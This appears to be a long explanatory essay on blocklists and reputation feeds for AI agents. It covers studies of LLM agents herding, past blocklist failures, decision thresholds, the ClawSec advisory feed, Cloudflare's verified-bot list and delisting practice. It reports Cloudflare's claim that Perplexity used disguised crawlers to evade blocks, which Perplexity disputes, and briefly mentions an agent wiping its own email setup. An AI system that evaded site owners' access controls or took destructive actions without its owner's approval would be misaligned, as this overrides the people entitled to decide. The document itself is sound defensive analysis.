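Language-model agents seem prone to following one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. They tested 13 models, each in 17 separate populations of agents. Every agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one population per model, the agents couldn't see each other's choices. In the other 16, they saw how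 many recommendations each song already had, and in half of these, the most recommended songs were also listed first.

When the agents could see the counts, their choices shifted from the ones they made independently. When only the counts were visible, the average shift, on the study's measure of divergence, was about nine times as large as it had been for people. When the songs were also sorted by popularity, it was four times as large. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

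People's early mistakes tended to fade. In 15 of the 16 human groups that could see download counts, later choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal. The agent populations' choices did not consistently move that way. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result, so newer models may do better still. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to songs while the agents read lyrics. Choosing songs also has no right answer, whereas an agent can sometimes check whether a translator delivered its work.

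Agents may be influenced by the number of others who have acted as well as the proportion. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, agents shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, agents shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

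In simulated networks of 1,000 agents, this produced tipping points. In one network, where agents had two contacts on average, a post about gun rights reached 73% of agents once about 1.6% started sharing it. The agents ran on a small model, Mistral 7B, and had instructions to maximise engagement, so these numbers are weak evidence of how far a warning would spread. But if warnings spread in a similar way, an agent with hundreds of contacts, such as one that runs a marketplace, might join a boycott sooner than a test with ten contacts would suggest.

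A publisher can build the same loop into a feed. If it lists any agent that ten others have refused, and subscribers' software reports each refusal back, the refusals caused by the listing will be counted as further support for it. Doug and Mira made a similar mistake on a small scale when they took each other's agreement as confirmation.

### Five failures that reached nearly everyone

In the older systems, a single bad update has sometimes reached a very large number of machines. Of the five best-documented cases, three involved blocklists and two involved systems that distribute security decisions in a similar way.

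| Case | Type of system | How long the publisher served the bad data | How long the effects lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirusoft, 2003 | Spam blocklist | Years, deliberately | Until each mail server stopped using the list |
| Google, 2009 | Blocklist of websites | About an hour | About 40 minutes per user in search, a day or more in Gmail |
| AHBL, 2015 | Spam blocklist | Indefinitely, deliberately | Until each mail server stopped using the list |
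| GlobalSign, 2016 | Certificate revocation | About a day or less | Up to four days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Detection rules | 78 minutes | About ten days for nearly all machines to return |

In August 2003 attackers flooded the servers of OsiruSoft, Jared's company, with traffic. Herbert (2003) told other network operators in *relays.osirusoft.com* that at least three spam blocklists had come under such attacks that week. On 26 August Jared made OsiruSoft's spam blocklist return "listed" for every address on the internet. The company later explained that queries to the list were overwhelming its network and that people would have ignored the problem if it had stopped replying.

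Widely used programs such as SpamAssassin and sendmail could check mail against the list, according to NSXDavid's *Osirusoft Blacklists The World*. Mail servers set to reject everything on the list began rejecting all mail, reportedly including the US Federal Trade Commission's servers. Scheidell (2003), in *Someone hacked anti-spam database. World bouncing email*, at first mistook the shutdown for a break-in. SpamAssassin's developers planned to remove the list from their next release, but other administrators had to change their settings by hand. In 2008 the company was still asking people on its website to stop using the list.

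The **Abusive Host Blocking List (AHBL)** ended in the same way, but with plenty of notice. Its publisher, Brielle Bruns, closed it in 2014 and gave a last warning on 26 December. *Reminder* (2014) reproduces that warning. In January 2015 the list began matching every address. Thousands of administrators had used it, and many had never revisited their settings.

Even this drastic step didn't get everyone's attention. Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) notes that many servers used the list only as one part of a spam score, so a match on every message raised all the scores a little, which an administrator could easily miss. Levine, who runs a small blocklist, describes a similar case in CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad* (2015). Levine returned "listed", along with insulting messages, for every query to misspelled versions of that list's address, but several years later the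 queries were still arriving as fast as ever.

On 31 January 2009, a Google employee accidentally added "/" to the company's list of harmful websites. Since every web address contains a slash, every search result carried the warning "This site may harm your computer". Google's engineers noticed quickly and restored the previous file. *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (The Next Web, 2009) reprints the company's first statement, which said that the list came from the non-profit StopBadware. Google then corrected this. *Google Sees Malware Everywhere* (Miller, 2009) reports that the list was Google's own and that StopBadware only helped to set the criteria. The warnings linked to StopBadware's website, and millions of worried users overwhelmed it.

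Gmail used the same data as only one of hundreds of signals, so the bad entry that affected every search result affected only part of the mail. According to *This morning's spam filter issue* (Taylor, 2009), Gmail sent some legitimate mail to spam folders over about two hours, and Google moved most of it back by the next day.

On 7 October 2016 the certificate authority GlobalSign revoked a certificate that linked two of its root certificates. It published the change in its revocation list, and nothing went wrong for nearly a week. On 13 October its live status service began to include the change, and some browsers started treating GlobalSign's intermediate certificates as revoked. Customers' websites relied on those certificates to prove their identity, so the browsers rejected the websites too. Dark Reading's *Thousands of Secure Websites Dubbed Insecure Due to Cert Error* (2016) reported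 that thousands of sites may have been affected.

Fastly's *GlobalSign TLS certificate revocation errors* blames inaccurate replies from GlobalSign's service, while in Infosecurity Magazine's *Certificate Snafu Forces Global Sites Offline*, GlobalSign blames browsers for drawing the wrong conclusion. Either way, correcting the service didn't end the problem, because users' machines could keep a wrong reply for four days. Fastly, which delivers websites for other companies, offered its customers new certificates that the stored replies didn't cover. The variety of checking methods also limited the damage. Many browsers didn't make live checks, which is partly why Fastly saw no notable fall in traffic across its customers.

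On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that contained new rules for detecting attacks, not accusations against anyone. One rule required CrowdStrike's software on Windows machines to compare 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing value crashed the machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests missed the mismatch because the rules they used accepted anything in the 21st field.

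CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. By 29 July about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company already released new software versions in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It didn't do this with detection rules, which it wanted to deliver quickly.

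### Slowing a bad update down

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release rules in stages as well. A new rule goes to a small test group first, then to successively larger groups, with time after each step to check for crashes or a surge of false positives.

A publisher of agent listings might send each update to 1% of subscribers immediately, to 10% after an hour, to half after two hours and to everyone after three. The average subscriber would wait about 2.4 hours. That delay matters little for ordinary listings, which often take days to appear anyway, but it matters a lot when an owner revokes a hijacked agent. Publishers could exempt such revocations, because an owner has little reason to accuse its own agent falsely. They should still stage any revocation of a credential on which other agents depend, since a GlobalSign revocation error in 2016 led some browsers to reject its customers'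 valid certificates.

Releasing a list in stages works only if someone notices the problem before the next stage. Google released its list in stages in 2009, but the rollout took 13 minutes, from 6:27 to 6:40 a.m., and the first users didn't get the corrected file until 7:10.

Staged release also works much better for large mistakes than for small ones. Crashed computers are hard to miss, but a wrongful refusal looks just like a correct one. If the first stage covers ten of the translator's 1,000 possible customers, perhaps none of them will need a translation that day, so a false entry against one agent can pass through every stage unnoticed.

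A subscriber could refuse to automatically load any update that would block too many parties. The limit has to apply to the number of partners blocked rather than the number of entries, because Google's mistake was a single entry one character long. For example, the subscriber could check each update against its dealings over the past week and hold it for human approval if it would have blocked more than 1% of its partners. This check might take a few seconds. An update blocking ten thousand newly registered fake agents would not trigger the limit, because the subscriber has never dealt with them.

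The delay would be longest in a real emergency. If attackers hijacked a platform that ran a tenth of a company's partners, a correct warning would have to wait for somebody to approve it, which could take all night. The limit should also apply to a whole day's updates combined, or an attacker could get around it by spreading false entries across many small updates. The limit would not have prevented CrowdStrike's crashes, because loading the rule caused them, and only a trial run on a spare machine would have caught that.

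**Parties never to block.** Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, recommend that blocklist publishers consider safeguards against accidentally listing reserved addresses, and mention a popular automated list that permanently excludes them. An operator could similarly keep a list of protected parties, such as its bank, its payment service and its own agents. Checking that list would take almost no time. But if a thief takes over a protected party, automatic blocking won't help until a person removes the protection. Well-known companies would get most of the benefit, because a small translation service would probably not be on anybody's list.

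Osirusoft and AHBL would have done far less harm if mail servers had looked for the two test entries that show whether a list is working. Levine proposed that servers do this once a week and ignore any list that failed. That would also catch lists whose domain has expired and passed to a speculator, since the new owner's server may reply to every query. A week is too long to keep using a list that blocks everything, but an agent could run the check every time it refreshed its copy of a list without noticeable delay.

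Lewis and Sergeant say that a publisher closing a list must never make it match the whole internet, and should give at least a month's warning. Levine came to disagree, arguing that neglected mail servers might need a shock before anyone would fix them. But the shock had little effect on AHBL's remaining users, so the automatic check looks like the better answer.

### Exposing copies and varying the sources

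The brakes above mainly stop an update that blocks far too many parties. Subscribers also need to know where each entry came from, so that one false accusation repeated by ten feeds doesn't look like ten accusations. A provenance label could contain the number of the original report, the reporter's signature and the names of the feeds that passed it on. Software would then count only original reports.

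Agents could label their refusals too. In the translator example, the third agent would publish "refused because others did; own check favourable". The fourth would then know about two bad results and one good one, and a favourable check of its own would make it two of each. Cascades could still start, but agents would keep adding new evidence, which could end them.

Reading a label takes almost no time, but a subscriber that requires two original reports has to wait for a second victim, who may take days to report the theft. A copier can also falsely label someone else's report as its own, and labels don't show when two honest reporters relied on the same faulty scanner.

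Using a variety of feeds reduces errors that labels can't expose, but by much less than the number of feeds suggests. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, 21 judges from one family would be worth about 1.8 independent judges, and 21 judges all from different families would be worth about 2.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors.

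Variety in the feeds used across the market may matter more than variety within one agent's subscriptions. Suppose the translator's 1,000 possible customers are split equally among ten unrelated feeds, each with an error rate of 0.5%. The translator still loses five customers on average. Its chance of losing at least 100 rises from 0.5% to about 5%, because ten publishers could now make a mistake. But it will almost never lose all 1,000, and a translator with 900 customers left can stay in business and show that the listing was wrong.

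Thieves also benefit from this. If only one of the ten feeds lists a thief, nine-tenths of the market will keep dealing with it until the other publishers list it too, which can take weeks.

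## What an agent should do when it finds a match

Even a carefully run feed is sometimes wrong, so an agent that finds a match has to respond without knowing whether the accusation is true. It can refuse to deal with the other agent, carry on, ask its operator or do something in between. The best choice depends on how likely the accusation is to be true and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

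### How sure the agent needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that the listed party is malicious, *C* the cost of wrongly refusing it, and *L* the cost of wrongly dealing with it. An agent that refuses pays *C* only if the party is honest, so refusing costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average. An agent that deals pays *L* only if the party is malicious, so dealing costs *pL* on average. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

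*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

The same rule covers other ways of acting on a listing, as in these invented examples.

| Action | *C* | *L* | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining one cheap deal | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Ending a contract | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Deleting a component in use | 50 | 20 | 71% |

The harms can be measured in any unit, because only their ratio matters. Declining a cheap translation does little harm when other translators are available, so a weak suspicion is enough reason to decline. Deleting a component may stop all the work that depends on it, so the agent should be fairly sure first.

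In the earlier worked example, a listed agent had a 55% chance of being malicious if 1% of all agents were, and an 11% chance if 0.1% were. At 11%, the subscriber should decline the cheap deal but keep the contract and the component. At 55%, it should also end the contract but still keep the component. An agent will rarely know *p* precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough because the thresholds are far apart.

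The calculation leaves out what the accused loses when it is wrongly refused. Suppose an honest translator would have made a profit of 10 on the cheap deal. Counting that loss raises *C* from 1 to 11 and the threshold from 5% to 35%. At a probability of 11%, a subscriber that considers only its own interests will refuse, even though refusing does more harm overall than dealing.

### Pausing before ending a contract

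An agent can often lower *C* by choosing a response it can undo. In the contract example, suppose it holds the next payment for a few hours while someone looks into the listing. The delay causes a loss of 1 if the partner is honest. If the partner is malicious, the hold prevents most of the harm but still leaves a loss of 2. The table shows the average loss for each choice.

| Probability that the partner is malicious | Carry on | Hold the payment | End the contract |
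|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.9 | 1 |

Holding the payment is cheapest when the probability is between 11% and 82%. Without that option, the agent should end the contract whenever the probability is above 50%, so being able to hold the payment prevents many wrongful terminations. It also lets the agent respond to suspicions too weak to justify ending the contract.

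Other decisions have similar middle options. An agent can disable a suspicious component but leave its files in place. If that lowers *C* from 50 to 5 and still prevents the loss of 20, the threshold falls from 71% to 20%. When dealing with an unfamiliar agent that appears on a blocklist, it could offer a smaller job or pay only on delivery.

A pause does more harm the longer it lasts. If each hour of delay does one unit of harm, holding an honest partner's payment for nine hours does almost as much harm as ending the contract. The operator therefore needs to decide in advance who will investigate and what the agent should do if nobody has answered by a deadline.

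Security practitioners disagree about how much of the response to a match to automate. Some block listed parties at once, some treat a listing as one piece of evidence among several, and some ask a person. Others prefer not to rely on blocklists at all.

### Blocking at once

The best argument for immediate blocking is that attacks happen faster than people can respond. A fraudulent agent can make 48 ten-minute deals while an operator sleeps for eight hours, and a malicious component can copy a password file in seconds.

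There can also be too much traffic to decide on each request individually. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) attributes 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day to the AI search company Perplexity, or about 35 to 70 a second. Cloudflare updated a blocking rule it maintains for its customers to recognise these requests. Quad9 and many network operators also block listed parties automatically.

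The need to respond quickly doesn't by itself justify a permanent block, because software can place a hold just as fast. Cloudflare's customers can choose to "challenge" suspicious visitors, which gives real people a chance to get through. Immediate blocking lets one bad update take effect everywhere before anyone notices, as happened in the Osirusoft and Google failures.

Immediate blocking makes most sense for decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and easy to reverse, such as refusing a connection from a stranger. It makes much less sense for a partner the agent has worked with for two years, because the agent has a lot to lose from a mistake and probably has other evidence to consider.

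### Adding the listing to other evidence

Spam filters often combine evidence by adding up points. SpamAssassin, for example, gives a message points for suspicious features, such as a match on a blocklist, and by default treats it as spam once the total reaches five. Gmail treated Google's list of harmful websites similarly, which limited the damage from a faulty entry in 2009.

An agent can combine a listing with other evidence by multiplying odds. In the earlier example, a listing alone gives a probability of 11%. If the agent has completed ten good jobs with this partner, and that record divides the odds by five, the probability falls to about 2%. If the partner has instead just asked for payment to a new account, and that request multiplies the odds by ten, the probability rises to 55%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a filter can give each piece of evidence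 a fixed number of points and add them up.

Carey Nachenberg, an engineer at the security company Symantec, favoured a similar approach for software. Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans* quotes Nachenberg arguing for combining blocklists and allowlists with reputations drawn from tens of millions of customers.

The main weakness of adding up evidence is that a thief can add fake praise, which costs less than a cent on some blockchains. If enough praise can cancel out a true accusation, the thief will buy it. An agent can reduce this problem by giving its own experience much more weight than strangers' reviews and by limiting how far praise can offset a listing for theft.

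A scoring system can also hide a broken source, as it did for some mail servers when the AHBL blocklist began matching every address.

Scoring works best for partners the agent already knows something about. With an unknown partner, the listing may be nearly all the evidence the agent has, so the score will depend almost entirely on how much the operator trusts the publisher.

### ClawSec's approval step

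The advisory feed ClawSec is a working example of asking a person first. The security company Prompt Security maintains it for OpenClaw and related agents. ClawHub's page for the feed shows the fields in a sample entry for the malicious skill "helper-plus":

| Field | Sample value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| id | GA-2026-001 | Keeps track of which advisories the agent has seen |
| type | malicious_skill | Separates intentional harm from a security flaw |
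| severity | critical | Sets how urgently to notify the user |
| title and description | Skill sends user data to an external server | Explains the problem |
| affected | helper-plus@1.0.0 and helper-plus@1.0.1 | Acts as the match key |
| action | Remove immediately | Recommends a response |
| published | 1 February 2026 | Dates the warning |
| exploitability_score and rationale | critical, with a short explanation | Shows how easily someone could cause the harm |

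None of these fields gives the probability that the entry is true. Severity and exploitability mostly describe *L*, the harm to expect if the entry is true. An agent that took "critical" to mean "almost certain" could delete a useful component on weak evidence. The sample also has no expiry date.

The documentation is also inconsistent about the exploitability score. It defines three levels, with "high" at the top, but the sample entry is rated "critical". One of the suggested commands selects only entries marked "high", so it would skip the sample's warning about a skill that is already stealing data.

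New entries have two main sources, according to Ecosyste.ms' *prompt-security/clawsec* (2026), which reproduces the project's introduction. A program searches the US National Vulnerability Database daily for flaws in OpenClaw and related software, and members of the public can report malicious skills and other incidents on GitHub. A maintainer has to approve each public report before the feed publishes it. The published entry links to the original report, so subscribers have somewhere to start checking, which many blocklists don't offer.

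The feed's manual recommends a routine check every 15 to 30 minutes, with at least five minutes between checks. The larger ClawSec suite scans when an agent starts or opens a new session, and the operator can add a scan every six hours. Because the vulnerability search runs daily, an agent that relies on the six-hourly scan could learn of a new flaw about 30 hours after the database publishes it. Checking every 15 minutes would cut that delay to just over 24 hours.

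According to Tessl's copy of the suite's manual, the software rejects any feed that lacks a valid signature from a key stored with the suite. An operator can turn this check off, but the manual allows that only temporarily, during an upgrade. The suite also includes a signed copy of the feed to fall back on. Blocking the download wouldn't let an attacker insert a forged warning, but it might keep the agent on an old copy that lacks the latest warnings.

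The protection applies only if the agent uses the built-in process. Both manuals also include short commands for fetching the feed by hand, and these check the file's format but not its signature. An agent that copied those commands would accept a forged file if it had the right format.

When an installed skill matches a warning about malicious software, the suite handles it as follows:

1. It notifies the user and shows the advisory and its severity.
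2. It recommends removing or disabling the skill.
3. It asks the user for explicit approval.
4. It acts only after the user agrees.

The standalone feed's manual is less clear. For critical advisories, it tells the agent to notify the user immediately and "take action", which an agent might reasonably interpret as permission to delete the skill. Deleting it is risky because the feed's crude name matching can confuse "helper" with "helper-plus".

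Requiring approval before deletion is sensible, because deleting a skill does a lot of harm if the warning is wrong. But the suite also waits for approval before disabling a skill. If the skill is sending out passwords, every minute of waiting adds to the damage, while disabling a harmless skill for an hour usually causes little trouble. It would be better to disable a skill at once when a signed advisory names its exact version as malicious, and ask before deleting it. Operators could exempt skills whose shutdown would interrupt something vital, such as a payment system.

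### What a person adds, and how long it takes

A person can notice things that a list leaves out. In AISI's hacking test, a human maintainer refused the malicious code. A person can also phone the accused, or remember that a company recently changed its name.

But asking a person takes time, and requests can grow faster than the staff who review them. Cloudflare keeps a list of bots whose identity and conduct it has checked, and its older documentation told applicants to expect a wait of up to several weeks. Laxman, in *BotBase for Operators*, says that annual submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023 and that staff had reviewed every one by hand. Cloudflare has now automated most of the process. Software checks for duplicates and tests the bot's proof of identity, and staff see only the unclear cases, with the reason already marked. Operators of agents could likewise let software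 handle clear, low-stakes decisions and send a person the few that are uncertain and high-stakes.

Frequent prompts also lead users to click through by habit. Researchers who study browser warnings have long found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. A poor list makes this worse. If only 11% of listed parties are malicious, about eight in nine prompts will be false alarms. A user who always clicks "continue" will usually be right, but will let through every malicious party on the list.

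Training may not fix this. Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, argues in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) that if educating users were going to work, it would have worked by now. He relies on anecdotes, such as the many people who opened a computer worm because it promised pictures of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. He recommends removing the dangerous choice instead, for example by stripping programs out of incoming email before anyone can click on them.

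ClawSec reduces repeated prompts by letting a security team suppress an advisory it has already reviewed. The team names the advisory and the skill, and records the date and a reason. Both names have to match, so the suppression doesn't hide a new warning about the same skill. But ClawSec doesn't require an expiry date, so a suppression could stay in place after the facts that justified it have changed.

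Approval is also useless if it comes from the wrong person or from someone without enough information to decide. Ash, the agent that wiped its own email setup, had approval from a researcher who was not its owner. And a user who sees only "critical: remove immediately" has no more information than the software had. The agent should show the user the evidence, explain how it identified the match, and keep the suspicious skill disabled or the payment on hold until the user answers.

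### Doing without lists of bad parties

In an essay, Ranum objects to the whole idea of blocking known threats, calling it "enumerating badness". The essay compares about 30 legitimate programs on Ranum's computer with the more than 75,000 viruses that an antivirus product could recognize. Keeping track of 30 good programs and refusing everything else is easier, and it stops viruses that nobody has discovered yet.

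Ranum describes an online banking project in which the client wanted to detect known attacks on its website and divert them. Ranum persuaded the client to list every valid web address for the site instead, and divert all other requests. By Ranum's account, the site held up well for years afterwards.

Scanner feeds have poor coverage, which gives this argument some support. An allowlist would have refused the scanners those feeds missed, but it would also have refused every legitimate agent that wasn't on the list.

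Schneier (2011), replying to Ranum in *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting*, argues that allowlists and blocklists suit different situations. An office gives keys to the few people it admits, while a casino admits everyone except the people on a list. Border control uses both kinds of list and gives extra attention to travellers who are on neither.

Nachenberg also objected that a complete allowlist is almost impossible to maintain, because users install millions of legitimate programs a day from hundreds of thousands of vendors. Ranum answers that a company needs to list only the programs it uses. Whether that works for agents depends on how often they need new partners. A payroll agent that deals with one bank and one tax office should probably use an allowlist. A shopping agent that looks for the cheapest seller of an unusual part can't list its sellers in advance.

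Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* treats blocklists as acceptable for quick fixes but not as the main defence. This seems right for agents, whose main defence can be to limit what each partner can do, whether or not anyone has accused it.

**Narrow permissions** give each partner only what its job requires, such as one document and a small deposit. **Contained execution** runs an unfamiliar component in a sealed-off part of the computer, where it can't reach passwords or other files. Short-lived credentials also help, because stolen ones soon stop working. Ranum cites the mail programs Postfix and Qmail as evidence that separation helps. Their designers split them into parts with limited permissions, and both have had remarkably few bugs.

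These limits lower *L*, so they also make false accusations less harmful. If the publisher in the translation example reduces its deposit from 20 to 2 and has little else at stake, the threshold for declining the deal rises from 5% to 33%. At a probability of 11%, the publisher can go ahead with the listed translator and risk little.

Containment also has limits, because a translator has to read a confidential manual to translate it. For jobs like that, the publisher still needs a way to decide whom to trust.

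### Cloudflare's list of verified bots

Cloudflare may run the largest allowlist for agents, because so many websites use its services. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* (2026) sets two conditions for inclusion. A bot must identify itself reliably, for instance by signing its requests or publishing its network addresses. It must also behave well, which includes making a reasonable number of requests and obeying robots.txt, the file where a website's owner tells bots which pages to avoid.

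Cloudflare's default settings used to exempt verified bots from blocking. Website owners can now set their own policies for AI bots, so verification no longer guarantees access. Cloudflare also uses the label "intermediary" for services that many people can operate, because a website owner might trust the company behind such a service without trusting all its users. It is experimenting with passing on information about the user behind each request, which would let owners refuse one bad user without refusing the whole service.

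Cloudflare removes a bot from the list if it breaks the rules, if an attacker takes over its addresses, or if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity. Customers had complained that the company was still reading their sites after they had blocked its two declared bots. Cloudflare investigated as follows:

1. It bought several new domains, which no search engine had indexed.
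2. It told all bots to stay away, using robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's declared bots.
3. It asked Perplexity's service questions about the domains.
4. Perplexity answered with details of what was on them.

Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, at addresses Perplexity had not published. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped when robots.txt disallowed access or it received a block page.

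Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, a tiny share of the 3 to 6 million. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page at a person's request is not a crawler, and noted that Google's own user-triggered tools don't always follow robots.txt.

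Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity got material from sites that had tried to keep it out. Perplexity's reply doesn't explain how it could describe pages on unindexed domains, although its occasional use of BrowserBase is perhaps one explanation. But a test on a few domains can't show who sent millions of requests elsewhere. If Perplexity is right about the volume, Cloudflare's new blocking rule may also have blocked other BrowserBase customers, much as blocklisting a shared address blocks everyone who uses it.

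Cloudflare both investigated and judged this case, and it sells protection against bots. Perplexity warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of a person's tools. Perplexity has an obvious interest in saying so, but Schneier had raised the same concern about Apple's control over iPhone apps, because an allowlist gives power to whoever maintains it.

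This power affects newcomers most. Cloudflare's older rules, the *Verified Bots Policy*, required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains. A new agent that websites block because it is unverified may struggle to reach that number. The current rules don't mention a minimum. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* also criticised the programme for dropping bots whose traffic goes quiet, which would affect small and seasonal services more than large ones.

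The process has become more open. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) reports that until 28 August 2026, applicants could wait indefinitely with no record of what was happening. They can now follow and edit their applications. Laxman says they can also see why Cloudflare rejected an application, although another page of Cloudflare's documentation tells them to ask customer support for the reason.

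### Vouching for contributors

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, have tried an allowlist based on personal trust. Language models have made it easy to produce plausible but worthless contributions, which maintainers have to spend time reviewing. Some projects have responded by refusing all outside contributions, according to *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026).

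The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's tool Vouch is less drastic. Willison (2026) explains in *7th February 2026* that people can't contribute until someone on the project vouches for them, and that the project can "denounce" very bad users to block them. Each project sets its own criteria. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* adds that only people with permission to change the project's code can vouch. The people they vouch for can't vouch for others, so a spammer who gets in can't admit fake accounts.

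This creates three groups, much like Schneier's border control: people the project trusts, people it refuses, and strangers. Strangers must get a busy maintainer's attention before they can contribute, though they don't have to disprove an accusation. This is easy for someone with friends on the project, but a capable programmer who knows nobody there may give up. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can burden well-meaning first-time contributors the most.

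Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch*, which reproduces the tool's documentation, explains that one project can read another's lists of trusted and denounced users. This could make entry easier for newcomers, who could earn trust once and use it in several projects. But a denunciation after a personal quarrel could spread just as easily, and the projects that copied it would again have a shared blocklist and all its problems.

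In *Show HN*, rosslazer describes an index that turns these personal judgements into scores. It collects Vouch files from across GitHub and gives more weight to vouches from projects with more stars, which users give to show approval. The developer plans to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. That would save maintainers time, but a maintainer who vouches for someone to correct spelling mistakes may not mean to recommend them for work on another project's security code. The weighting also favours people who already have contacts at popular projects.

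GitHub is considering rules about the contribution itself, such as requiring each proposed change to refer to an issue already on the project's list. A newcomer could follow such a rule without knowing anyone, but so could many of the language models that caused the problem.

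## Correcting a wrong listing and answering for the harm

The operator of a wrongly listed agent has to disprove an accusation it may never have seen. Suppose a publisher has listed the honest translation agent as a thief. Its operator has to discover the listing, persuade the publisher to remove it, and wait for the removal to reach everyone who copied the list. By then the operator may have lost weeks of business and will want to know who should pay for the loss.

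### Finding out and asking for removal

Email senders usually learn of a listing from the rejection message when their mail bounces. Agents have no such convention. If a customer's agent breaks off the deal without giving a reason, the translator can't tell whether it has been listed or the customer has changed their mind. Its operator can look up its match keys in the main public feeds every day, but can't check private lists or copies it doesn't know about. Subscribers could solve most of this problem by including the feed's name and the listing's number in each refusal. Thieves would also learn of their listings a little sooner, though they could infer much the same from a sudden run of refusals.

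The operator then needs someone to contact. In their guidelines for spam blocklists, Lewis and Sergeant say publishers should state their criteria for adding and removing entries and list no one for any other reason. They even accept "spite listings" of people who have insulted the publisher, as long as the published criteria mention them. They also say the publisher should record the reason for each listing and preferably make the record public, though it can withhold details that would help spammers. It should offer a private way to request removal and reply within two days. It should never take more than seven days unless it has already told the person that further discussion is pointless.

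A blocklist operator also must not use its own list to block removal requests. The operator of an agent feed could easily make this mistake by taking appeals through its own agent, which would refuse to talk to anyone on the list.

Some spam lists remove an address on request, without question. Lewis and Sergeant favour this for lists with fast automatic detection, because an address that is still sending spam will be back on the list almost immediately. The publisher can limit how often people ask and lengthen the listing each time. This policy would suit a feed that lists agents for flooding servers with requests, which software can detect in minutes, but not one that lists agents for stealing deposits. The publisher hears of a theft only from a victim, so each unquestioned removal could let the agent steal another deposit. For theft, the publisher could mark the entry "disputed" while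 it investigates, and subscribers could hold payments to the agent without refusing to deal with it.

Expiry dates help operators who never find out that their agent is listed. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that listings expire automatically unless the reason for them persists, and that publishers periodically review entries they added by hand. In their experience, some automated lists become less accurate the longer it has been since the last detection. But a thief can stay quiet until its entry expires. A publisher could respond by starting with a 30-day term and doubling it for each repeat offence. A thief caught four times under the same identity would then be listed for 450 days in total, and an honest agent listed once by mistake for at most 30.

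### Paying to get off a list

Some blocklist publishers have charged for removal or demanded a donation to charity. Lewis and Sergeant say publishers must not do this, even in exchange for faster handling, and advise subscribers to avoid lists that do. They think the practice comes "perilously close" to extortion. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) described their advice as controversial.

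A fee for appeals can be justified because reviewing them takes work and a charge discourages spammers from filing repeatedly. But it also gives the publisher an income from its own mistakes. In the earlier worked example, removing the about 500 honest agents on the list at $50 each would bring in $25,000. A fee also doesn't separate honest operators from dishonest ones, since a thief who takes $1,000 a day will readily pay it, while a small translator may not be able to. A deposit that the publisher returns after a successful appeal would work better, provided that forfeited deposits go to someone other than the publisher.

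Only the reviewer can withdraw feedback on the ERC-8004 registry, and the record stays visible, so the translator does not even have a publisher to pay for its removal. But this also means that nobody can bribe or threaten a publisher into deleting a true complaint.

### How long a correction takes to spread

The table shows two hypothetical corrections of a wrong listing. The two-day and seven-day limits come from Lewis and Sergeant, and the other times are invented.

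| Stage | Everyone is prompt | Everyone is slow |
|---|---|---|
| The operator finds out | 1 hour | 14 days |
| The publisher decides | 2 days | 7 days |
| Subscribers refresh their copies | 15 minutes | 1 day |
| Total for direct subscribers | About 2 days | 22 days |
| Feeds that copied the entry | 1 more day | Possibly never |

Faster downloads would hardly help in either case. When the parties act promptly, nearly all the delay is the time the publisher takes to decide. When they are slow, most of the delay passes before the operator learns of the listing, and attaching a reason to each refusal would fix that.

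Copies of a listing are the hardest to correct because edited copies can remain after the original is removed. A copy that keeps the original expiry date will eventually lapse. The first publisher could also give the translator a signed statement that names the listing and the date it was removed. The translator could show this to any partner whose feed still carried the accusation, and the partner could check the signature without contacting anyone.

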